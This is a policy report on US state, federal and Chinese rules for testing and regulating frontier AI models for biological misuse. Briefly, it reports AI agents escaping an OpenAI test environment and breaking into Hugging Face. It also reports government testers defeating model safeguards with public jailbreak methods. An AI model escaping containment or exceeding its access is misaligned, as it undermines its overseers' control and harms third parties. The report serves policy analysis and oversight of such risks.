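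The result would be the same if the safeguards had failed and the user had obtained a complete and accurate answer, because the duty to report begins only once harm occurs. Stealing the weights of a model with dangerous biological skills would likewise trigger a report only if the theft led to death or injury. The July FRONTIER Act would require a report of the theft itself.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) propose a better trigger, which would require reports of information that is unexpected, shows advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or reveals a failure of safety or security. This would probably cover the successful request and the stolen weights. It would rightly exclude routine refusals, since a large chatbot service may refuse many suspicious questions a day, most of them from students or curious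 people.

The list is so narrow that it has already left out a cyberattack. In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and then asked the state to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported.

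### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not seem to have collected a penalty under SB 53 or publicly sued for one. The first public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A vague biological threshold could lead to the same argument, and the company that wrote it would have the advantage. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said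 that SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53, but the statutes cited on its first page are the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant and court orders to stop the alleged practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta may have chosen these laws because he wanted court orders, and SB 53's own enforcement section provides only for a fine.

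The case is about cybersecurity, but the same older laws could apply to a company that misled the public about its biological safeguards. In November, four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing systems that the groups say proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties.

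California may well tighten its rules. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to study mandatory independent verification, auditors working inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, with recommendations due on November 16, according to Moses. At the start of December, Bonta and a state senator proposed a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development, CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

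### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm from biological weapons. The amendments appear to have removed that ban, which was the provision closest to a limit on biological capability.

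The main remaining difference is how quickly developers must report critical safety incidents. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The shorter deadline helps little with biological misuse. Arnold and Llerena found that California, New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, so a blocked attempt is no more reportable in New York than in California.

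The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the attorney general can enforce the act.

Illinois is the only other state known to have passed a comparable law in 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July. It is the first of the three laws to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk includes mass casualties through weapons assistance, and the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). An auditor could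 therefore fault a company for skipping a biological test it had promised to run, but not for choosing a weak test.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
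| Limit on biological capability | None | None | None |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers rarely build a separate model for each state. A safety framework published for California is also available to people elsewhere.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws since 2025, so far without success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That November, supporters tried to put a similar provision in the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general objected in a letter to Congress, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill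 without the provision.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The order did not repeal any state law, which a president has no power to do. California's laws are among the task force's targets, according to Moses, but the federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would struggle to argue that federal law overrides them, because Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk that they could conflict with. A free speech argument might be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. An AI developer could make a similar case against having to publish its views on risk.

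Congress remains the more serious threat to the state laws. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026 would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The three main proposals now in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state standard.

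### Whether the laws reach Chinese developers

SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains a frontier model, with no exception for foreign companies. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. A Chinese company that offers a model to users in either state could therefore have the same duties as OpenAI. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so it would be a large frontier developer if it trained a model above the compute threshold.

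That threshold probably excludes many Chinese models. Kimi K2 used about 3% of the threshold amount of computation, and outsiders often cannot check newer models because their developers do not publish how much they used.

Chinese models with open weights expose another gap in these laws. If an American company downloads one and runs it for customers in California, it is not the model's frontier developer, because it did not train the model. The Chinese company may be the frontier developer, but it might have no office, staff or paying customers in the state. A California court would first have to decide whether it had jurisdiction over the Chinese company, and a penalty would be very hard to collect if that company had no American assets. Neither state is known to have acted against a Chinese developer under these laws.

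## Testing of models by the US government

No state or federal law gives officials the right to test a model. The federal government nevertheless tests frontier models for biological risk, often before release and with their safeguards reduced. It depends on developers to hand over the models, and it has no power to stop a launch if the results are bad. An executive order of June 2026 set up a second testing arrangement, but it deals with hacking and does not mention biology.

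### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and cannot regulate AI companies. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute after Executive Order 14110. The order has since been revoked, but the institute still operates under its new name, with a narrower mandate.

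Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He said it would make voluntary agreements with companies, lead unclassified evaluations of their models, assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries and oppose foreign rules that burden American firms.

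Biology therefore remained within the scope of testing, though "demonstrable" could be a hard standard to meet. A tester can demonstrate a hacking skill by having the model break into a practice network, but nobody can safely do the equivalent with a biological weapon. The evidence has to come from substitutes, such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks, which a sceptical official can always call inconclusive.

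In National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, Biden directed NIST to test whether AI models could promote the development of biological and chemical weapons. The memorandum places no duty on the companies. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological security, points out that Trump left the memorandum in place when he revoked Biden's order.

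Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Chris Fall, CAISI's director in May 2026, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out after four days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened expertise at NIST and CAISI.

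### What the AI Action Plan recommended on biology

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that the most powerful AI systems might soon create new national security risks, including in the development of biological weapons. It recommends that the government evaluate frontier models for these risks. CAISI would lead the evaluations, working with the developers and with agencies that have the relevant expertise, and would update the tests as models improved.

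The plan's other biosecurity measures are about synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order from commercial suppliers. According to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, the administration recommended that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen the ordered sequences and verify their customers. It also wanted an enforcement mechanism, because until then the government had relied on institutions to attest that they complied. These measures make sense as a second line of defence, since someone who learns a procedure from a model still needs the material, but they would not affect buyers without federal funding.

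The plan is not binding. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues wrote that its priorities had "yet to be translated into new policies". Trump's May 2025 executive order had superseded the federal framework for screening DNA orders and called for a revision, and the White House science office had still not published its revised policy on biological research. The administration's proposals for AI legislation, released in March 2026, contained no safeguards for biological risk.

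That verdict seems slightly too harsh on the testing recommendation, which led NIST to sign new agreements with AI companies and renegotiate its existing ones to reflect the plan.

### How a test proceeds

The AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios that the two earlier partnerships were continuing under updated memorandums of understanding. The five companies did not include Meta, one of the largest American developers.

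The government has not published the current agreements, so it is unclear how much notice a company must give before a launch, whether it has to submit every major model, and what it may withhold. A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do and is not enforceable in court, so a company could probably withdraw without paying anything.

The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after their public release. NIST says developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

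Testing a model without its safeguards helps show whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. Suppose a model with its normal safeguards gives correct and usable answers to 3 out of 100 difficult questions about failed experiments. If the version without safeguards answers 70 correctly, the model has the skill and only the safeguards keep users from getting it. If that version answers 4, the model is mostly unable to answer the questions and the safeguards make little difference. The two cases call for different precautions, because someone who stole the model's weights would get a capable assistant in the first case and very little help in the second.

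Testers also need the normal version to find out how easily a determined user can get around its refusals. They cannot judge whether a product is safe just from a high score on a test without safeguards or from a few blocked requests.

CAISI runs the tests with help from the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it convenes. The government created the taskforce in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, among others. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes TRAINS as the body that evaluates the models, but according to NIST, whose account is safer to rely on, evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and give regular feedback through the taskforce.

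The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use the government's secret knowledge of biological weapons. A good test of whether a model could help someone make such a weapon has to focus on the steps where real attempts have failed, and much of what is known about those failures comes from old weapons programmes and intelligence work.

According to NIST, the agreements are for sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements". If CAISI finds a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, it can tell the company, which can fix the problem before launch or decide that it is minor and launch anyway.

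By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break the number down, so it might include repeated tests of one model, tests of Chinese models that CAISI obtained without an agreement, and tests that covered only cybersecurity. Without a breakdown and the number of frontier models released in the same period, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI tested most of them.

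The government used to publish more about its tests. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart released a joint report on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It covered the model's biological capabilities and how well its safeguards worked, and the Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) found "significant shortcomings" in both. The testers got around the safeguards in most cases with methods that were already public. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024. CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models but does not appear to have released biological results for a new American one.

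| What is public | What is not |
|---|---|
| CAISI's mandate includes biosecurity | How many of the 40-plus evaluations covered biology |
| Which five companies had agreements in May 2026 | The terms of those agreements |
| Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards | Which models, and how close the tested version was to the released one |
| Biological results for two American models from 2024 | Biological results for their successors |
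| Experts from several agencies can take part | The questions, the baseline for uplift and any level that CAISI considers too high |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Attackers could learn from published test questions which steps matter, and developers could train their models to do well on those questions. But neither reason applies to a list of the models tested, or to a statement of whether the evaluators thought the safeguards were adequate. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so it may bring out more about federal testing than the federal government does.

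### NIST's unfinished guidance on misuse

NIST has also written guidance that companies could use for their own tests. It published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024 and a second version in January 2025, days before Biden left office. It recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, protect its weights from theft, measure the risk of misuse, make sure they can manage that risk before deployment, and watch for misuse afterwards.

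The second draft added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse. It also put more weight on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. Marginal risk is close to uplift and likewise depends on the baseline. Under the draft, the developer decides how much added risk is acceptable.

Public comment on the draft of NIST's AI 800-1 closed in March 2025, and NIST does not seem to have issued a final version. The delay matters even though the guidance would be voluntary, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices. The state's attorney general could compare a company's biological testing with a final federal text, but a company can much more easily ignore a draft from a previous administration.

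A related effort on specialised models also seems to have stalled. In October 2024 the institute asked for advice on AI models built for chemistry and biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024) urged the institute to clarify which of these models could have dangerous capabilities that require precautions. No such guidance appears to have followed.

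### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after growing concern about the hacking skills of new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In May the White House had been considering requiring models to gain approval before deployment, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Trump postponed an earlier draft of the order because he did not want anything to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, he told reporters, according to CBS News.

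The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is milder. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.

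The second was to design a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The release to partners may come well before the public launch.

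#### Whether biology enters anywhere

The order does not mention biology, pathogens or weapons of mass destruction. The purpose section refers to "new national security considerations", which might include them, but it goes on to discuss cybersecurity and intellectual property. Section 2 is about defending computer systems. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise crimes such as computer fraud and identity theft. Section 3 provides for assessing cyber capabilities only, and the covered models are those above the cyber threshold. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also conclude that the review leaves out biological risks.

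Once the government has access to a model that qualifies because of its cyber skills, its biologists could presumably test it too, if the confidentiality terms allow that use. Such a model will often be strong in biology, because the models that are best at hacking tend to be the most capable in general. But no one is required to run such tests, and a model with exceptional biological skills but mediocre hacking skills would not be covered.

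Thirty days would also limit what testers could learn. In that time they could run sets of questions and have experts probe the safeguards. A controlled study of whether the model helps novices do better in a laboratory takes longer, once recruitment and training are included. Such a study would give the most direct evidence of uplift.

#### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal the contents. The next day, officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to release it to the public. In September, CBS News found that it was still unpublished.

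Details of the framework come from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Neither of the last two terms has a clear definition. "National security risks" is broader than the order's wording and could in principle include biology. But in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House official says the framework grew out of the June order, and the article describes the tests as assessments of offensive cyber capability. It seems safer to assume that the framework doesn't cover biology until a published text includes it.

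During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would review the models. The government wants to test models that are nearly ready for launch, so the results should apply fairly well to the released product. However, the company would get the results after it has set a launch date, when it has the most to lose from a delay.

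Excluding open-weight models is the framework's most serious gap for biological risk, even if officials later add biology to the tests. After a bad result, a developer can tighten a closed model's safeguards or withdraw it, but can do neither once people have downloaded an open one. Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the exclusion also covers the open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. Those companies would probably not have joined a voluntary American review anyway.

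Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that firms that had not been briefed would not opt in because they knew too little about the terms.

The two testing arrangements differ in several ways:

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | Several agencies; the NSA decides which models are covered |
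| Subject | National security risks, including biology | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Models | Those that developers submit | Closed models above a classified threshold, if developers submit them |
| Access before release | Yes, for an undisclosed period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Power to compel access | None | None |
| Power to block release | None | None |

The White House has also asked that American testers see new models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. In 2024 the US and UK institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If a company allows a fixed number of weeks for outside testing, letting the Americans go first leaves less time for the British institute, which has been a major source of independent evidence on biological safeguards.

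### What happens after a bad result

If CAISI finds that an unreleased model can give novices expert biological help and that a simple trick defeats the model's safeguards, it can tell the company and warn the other agencies in TRAINS. It cannot order a delay, and it has no rule that defines the result as unacceptable. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that no central US body has the power to regulate AI safety, and that CAISI can assess models only on a voluntary basis.

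The June order does not help here because it covers a different subject, and section 3(c) bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A president might try to use another statute in an emergency, but officials would have to improvise with a launch days away.

In practice a company would probably heed a warning from government scientists, because it would have a hard time explaining to a court, or to the public after an attack, why it had ignored one. It may also sell to the government or need its goodwill. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says the voluntary framework has "mandatory implications". Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, went further and called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

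Thierer's description goes too far on the present evidence. A licence is a permission that an authority can refuse, and no American company needs permission to release a model. Under this report's labels, both arrangements are voluntary for companies. They would become required in practice only if an agency made some permission depend on them. Informal pressure is also an unreliable way to prevent biological misuse. It works best on large companies with federal contracts and reputations to protect, and less well on a new AI laboratory that is short of money and wants attention.

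On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Unlike the June order, it includes biosecurity among the risks. The companies still largely decide what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

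### The case for voluntary testing

Supporters can argue first that this approach allows tests to change quickly. NIST drafted its agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with AI, and CAISI can change a test as soon as a model becomes too capable for it. A regulator that had put the test into a rule would have to go through rulemaking again. Speed matters because evaluation already lags behind model development. Experts at a January 2026 meeting on AI and biology repeatedly identified this gap as a central problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a science policy group.

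Candour is probably the better argument. A company that hands over a model without safeguards is showing the government its product at its most dangerous. It may do this willingly for a body that offers advice and cannot fine it. If the test could stop the launch, the company's lawyers would want to control what the testers saw, and might discourage staff from looking for problems that they would then have to disclose.

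The third argument is that testing gives companies and the government access to each other's secrets. Companies benefit from classified knowledge about weapons, and the government sees unreleased models. This is a strong argument for government testing but a weak one for keeping it voluntary, because officials could use the same classified knowledge in a compulsory test.

The candour argument also has limits. Voluntary testing is most informative about companies that already take the risk seriously. A developer that expects an embarrassing result can decline to submit its model, and few people would notice because there is no public list of tested models. Separating advice from enforcement, as American aviation does, could keep some of the benefit. Pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, while a separate regulator can ground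 aircraft. CAISI could similarly remain an adviser if another body could require a test and delay a release. That would need a statute, and Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) records calls for one on the day Trump signed the order.

### Who sets the standard, and what should follow

Some critics object more to the design of the testing than to its being voluntary. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. There is no outside validation, so no independent expert could notice a flawed benchmark. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, act as third-party assessors, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. She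 also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

As long as the framework is voluntary, a developer whose model the NSA wrongly includes loses a month at most. Wrongly excluding a model is more worrying, and the same risk applies equally to CAISI's biological tests. If a weak test misses a dangerous skill, the model goes on sale and the government appears to have found it safe. Liu's remedy would suit biology well, because the Energy Department's national laboratories are research centres of the kind she has in mind, and several have worked on biological defence for decades.

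Raj Panjabi, who was the top biosecurity official in Biden's White House, is more concerned with what happens after the test. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he recalls a 2023 alert that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had agreed beforehand that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president. He argues that AI and biology need the same discipline, with observable triggers and an action agreed in advance for each.

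He proposes three triggers:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgment. This calls for independent testers to red-team models before deployment.
- A customer orders a dangerous DNA sequence designed by AI, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for watermarks and tracing in biological design tools.
- There is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

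Panjabi is right that this is missing. CAISI can measure something close to his first trigger, but no official has said what level of uplift would be too much or what the government would do about it. His list only partly provides this. Officials would detect the first trigger by testing before deployment, so that testing cannot also be the response. A proper response would be something like delaying deployment until the safeguards pass a second test, and currently only the company can decide to do that.

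Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI authority that includes defining thresholds and issuing binding rules on biological threats. The tests would examine, among other things, whether a model can help non-experts overcome gaps in tacit knowledge, and the results would have to be reproducible. The rules could also cover models below the compute thresholds if their biological capabilities were strong enough.

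One proposal is for federal agencies, until Congress acts, to make AI companies meet basic biological safety requirements before they receive contracts, grants or research partnerships. This would need no new statute. Test results would then matter to any company that wants to sell to the government, but a developer with no federal business could ignore them.

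## China's binding rules for generative AI services

Chinese officials can refuse permission to launch an AI model if it powers a chatbot or similar service open to the public in mainland China, whereas no American authority can refuse permission to launch any AI model. The Chinese power comes from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July and which took effect in August. The Measures do not mention biology, pathogens or weapons, so an official who wants to use them against biological misuse has to rely on general wording about national security, terrorism and illegal activity.

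### Which services the Measures cover

Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. A commentary from the law firm Han Kun, *平衡与发展* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023), traces the exemption to public comments on the April 2023 draft. The exemption spares developers most of the paperwork before launch and reassures companies that want generative AI only for their own office work.

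The Measures have no compute threshold or revenue test, so a start-up with a small model has the same duties as Alibaba. For biology, this is an advantage over the American state laws. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service, so a developer is still a provider when its model reaches the public through other companies' apps.

The strictest duty, in Article 17, applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase, but in practice it covers most public chatbots. Whether the duty applies does not depend on how dangerous a model's knowledge is. The maker of a laboratory assistant that answers only technical questions from biologists could argue that its product does not influence public opinion,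 although such a product might be more useful for biological misuse than any chatbot.

### Whether prohibited content includes biology

Article 4 forbids providers and users to generate content that incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, promotes separatism, advocates terrorism or extremism, or spreads ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity or false and harmful information. It also forbids any other content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. Another paragraph bars providers from endangering other people's physical and mental health.

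The ban on advocating terrorism is a poor fit for biological misuse, because instructions for growing a pathogen do not advocate anything and the person asking for them may have no political cause. The national security clause fits better, because Article 3 of China's Biosecurity Law describes biosecurity as an important part of national security. An official could therefore treat instructions for making a biological weapon as prohibited content under a fairly natural reading of that clause.

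Article 4 is a rule about content, so it works best when a single output is plainly illegal. Less obvious help is harder to prohibit this way, because uplift often comes from combining many outputs that are harmless on their own. Suppose a user describes a failed cell culture and the model suggests a lower temperature. This is ordinary laboratory advice that would be legal in any textbook. It becomes dangerous only because of what the user is growing, and perhaps only when combined with dozens of earlier answers.

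### The duty to stop, correct and report

Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activities must warn the user, limit the account or end the service, keep the records and report the activities to the authorities.

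The second part goes further than California's law when a user keeps asking for help with a pathogen and the model refuses every time. In China, preparing to commit a crime can itself be a crime, so if the conversations show what the user is planning, the company probably has to report them. The duty applies even if no one is injured and the model gives no help.

But the duty starts only when the provider "discovers" the activity, and Article 14 does not require anyone to look for it, so a company that cannot spot suspicious biology questions will discover very little. The only deadline is "promptly", whereas California sets fixed deadlines that let a court tell whether a report was late.

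### How a filing works

Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which is a registration of how the system works. On this basis the CAC has built a separate register of generative AI services. For a company that wants to open a new chatbot to the public, the process generally goes like this:

1. The company tests its own model and training data and writes a security assessment. The benchmark was at first TC260-003 (2024), a technical document from the standards committee, and is now the national standard that replaced it.
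2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's office in its province, usually with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked words and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the papers and try out the model through a test account.
4. The national CAC reviews the case and, if satisfied, adds the service to the register with a filing number.

A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office, according to the CAC's latest notice on the register, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Every app already online must show the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, in a prominent place or on its product page.

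The CAC does not appear to have published the questions its own officials ask a model, how many wrong answers they accept or whether any of the questions concern biology. It also lists only the services that passed. A company that fails can fix the problems and apply again, but until it passes it has no number to display and cannot lawfully open the service. The rules on algorithm filing give officials 30 working days to register an application if it is complete or explain what is missing. The Measures set no such limit for the security assessment, so officials can also delay a launch without formally refusing it.

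The register grew from 748 filed services and 435 registered apps at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) to 1,245 services and 955 apps by October 31, 2026. The CAC added 133 services in September and October alone, or more than three per working day. Provincial offices share the work, but at that rate officials can hardly be running careful biological tests on each model. It would be feasible to ask each model a few dozen questions about pathogens, but not to run a controlled study with human participants.

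According to the notice, only one service on the register changed its details in those two months. This figure may matter more for biology, because developers often update their models and an update can make a model much better at biology. Some companies probably file new versions as new services, but many updates seem likely to reach users without a fresh assessment.

Article 19 gives officials a strong power to look further. Providers must explain the sources, scale and types of their training data and how their algorithms work, and must give inspectors the necessary technical support. (The official Chinese text has "scale" where the English translation has "models".) An inspector could plausibly use this power to demand a version of the model without its filters, whereas CAISI can only request one. Inspectors must also keep what they learn confidential, so companies have less reason to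 fear for their trade secrets.

### Penalties

The Measures' own penalties are light. Under Article 21, regulators first apply other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. Where those laws do not cover a violation, regulators may issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, they can suspend the service. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the drafters removed the fines and the power to terminate services that were in the April 2023 draft.

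Suspension would hurt a large AI company far more than a modest fine. More than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026), and a suspended chatbot would lose its users to rivals within days. Ignoring an order to correct a violation can also be a crime under China's Criminal Law if the consequences are serious, and those responsible can face up to three years in prison.

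In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, published by the law firm Merits & Tree. No publicly known case has involved help with a pathogen.

The assessment, filing and reporting are therefore mandatory, but little of their content deals with biology.

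### The Biosecurity Law

The Biosecurity Law, which took effect in April 2021, covers epidemics, laboratory safety, biotechnology research, genetic resources, invasive species and biological weapons. Most of its duties fall on those who handle living material, such as laboratories, hospitals and importers. It does not mention AI, and no article requires the developer of a general-purpose model to test the model, filter its answers or report on it.

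Article 61 comes closest. It bans developing, making, acquiring or using biological weapons, and it bans inciting, funding or assisting others to do so "in any way". Written instructions are a form of assistance, so the ban could cover a model's text output. But assisting someone normally requires knowing what they intend to do, and a company whose chatbot answers millions of people a day does not know that about any particular user. The ban would apply to a developer that deliberately built a model for weapons work, or that kept serving a customer after learning of a plot. It probably does not apply to a developer that was merely careless. The law does not seem to attach a specific fine to this article.

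Article 62 may offer more scope for regulating AI models. It directs government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technologies that people could use for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to supervise the listed items. Officials could try to list certain AI models or model weights as a technology. No department is known to have done so, and a general-purpose model would fit poorly on a list with toxins and fermenters.

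### The Cybersecurity Law and its AI article

The amended Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI since January 1, 2026. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision". The full paragraph is in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, a translation of an essay by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, who reads the article as building security into the whole process of innovation. The article may well lead to new rules, but by itself it only states goals, with no duty on any company and no penalty.

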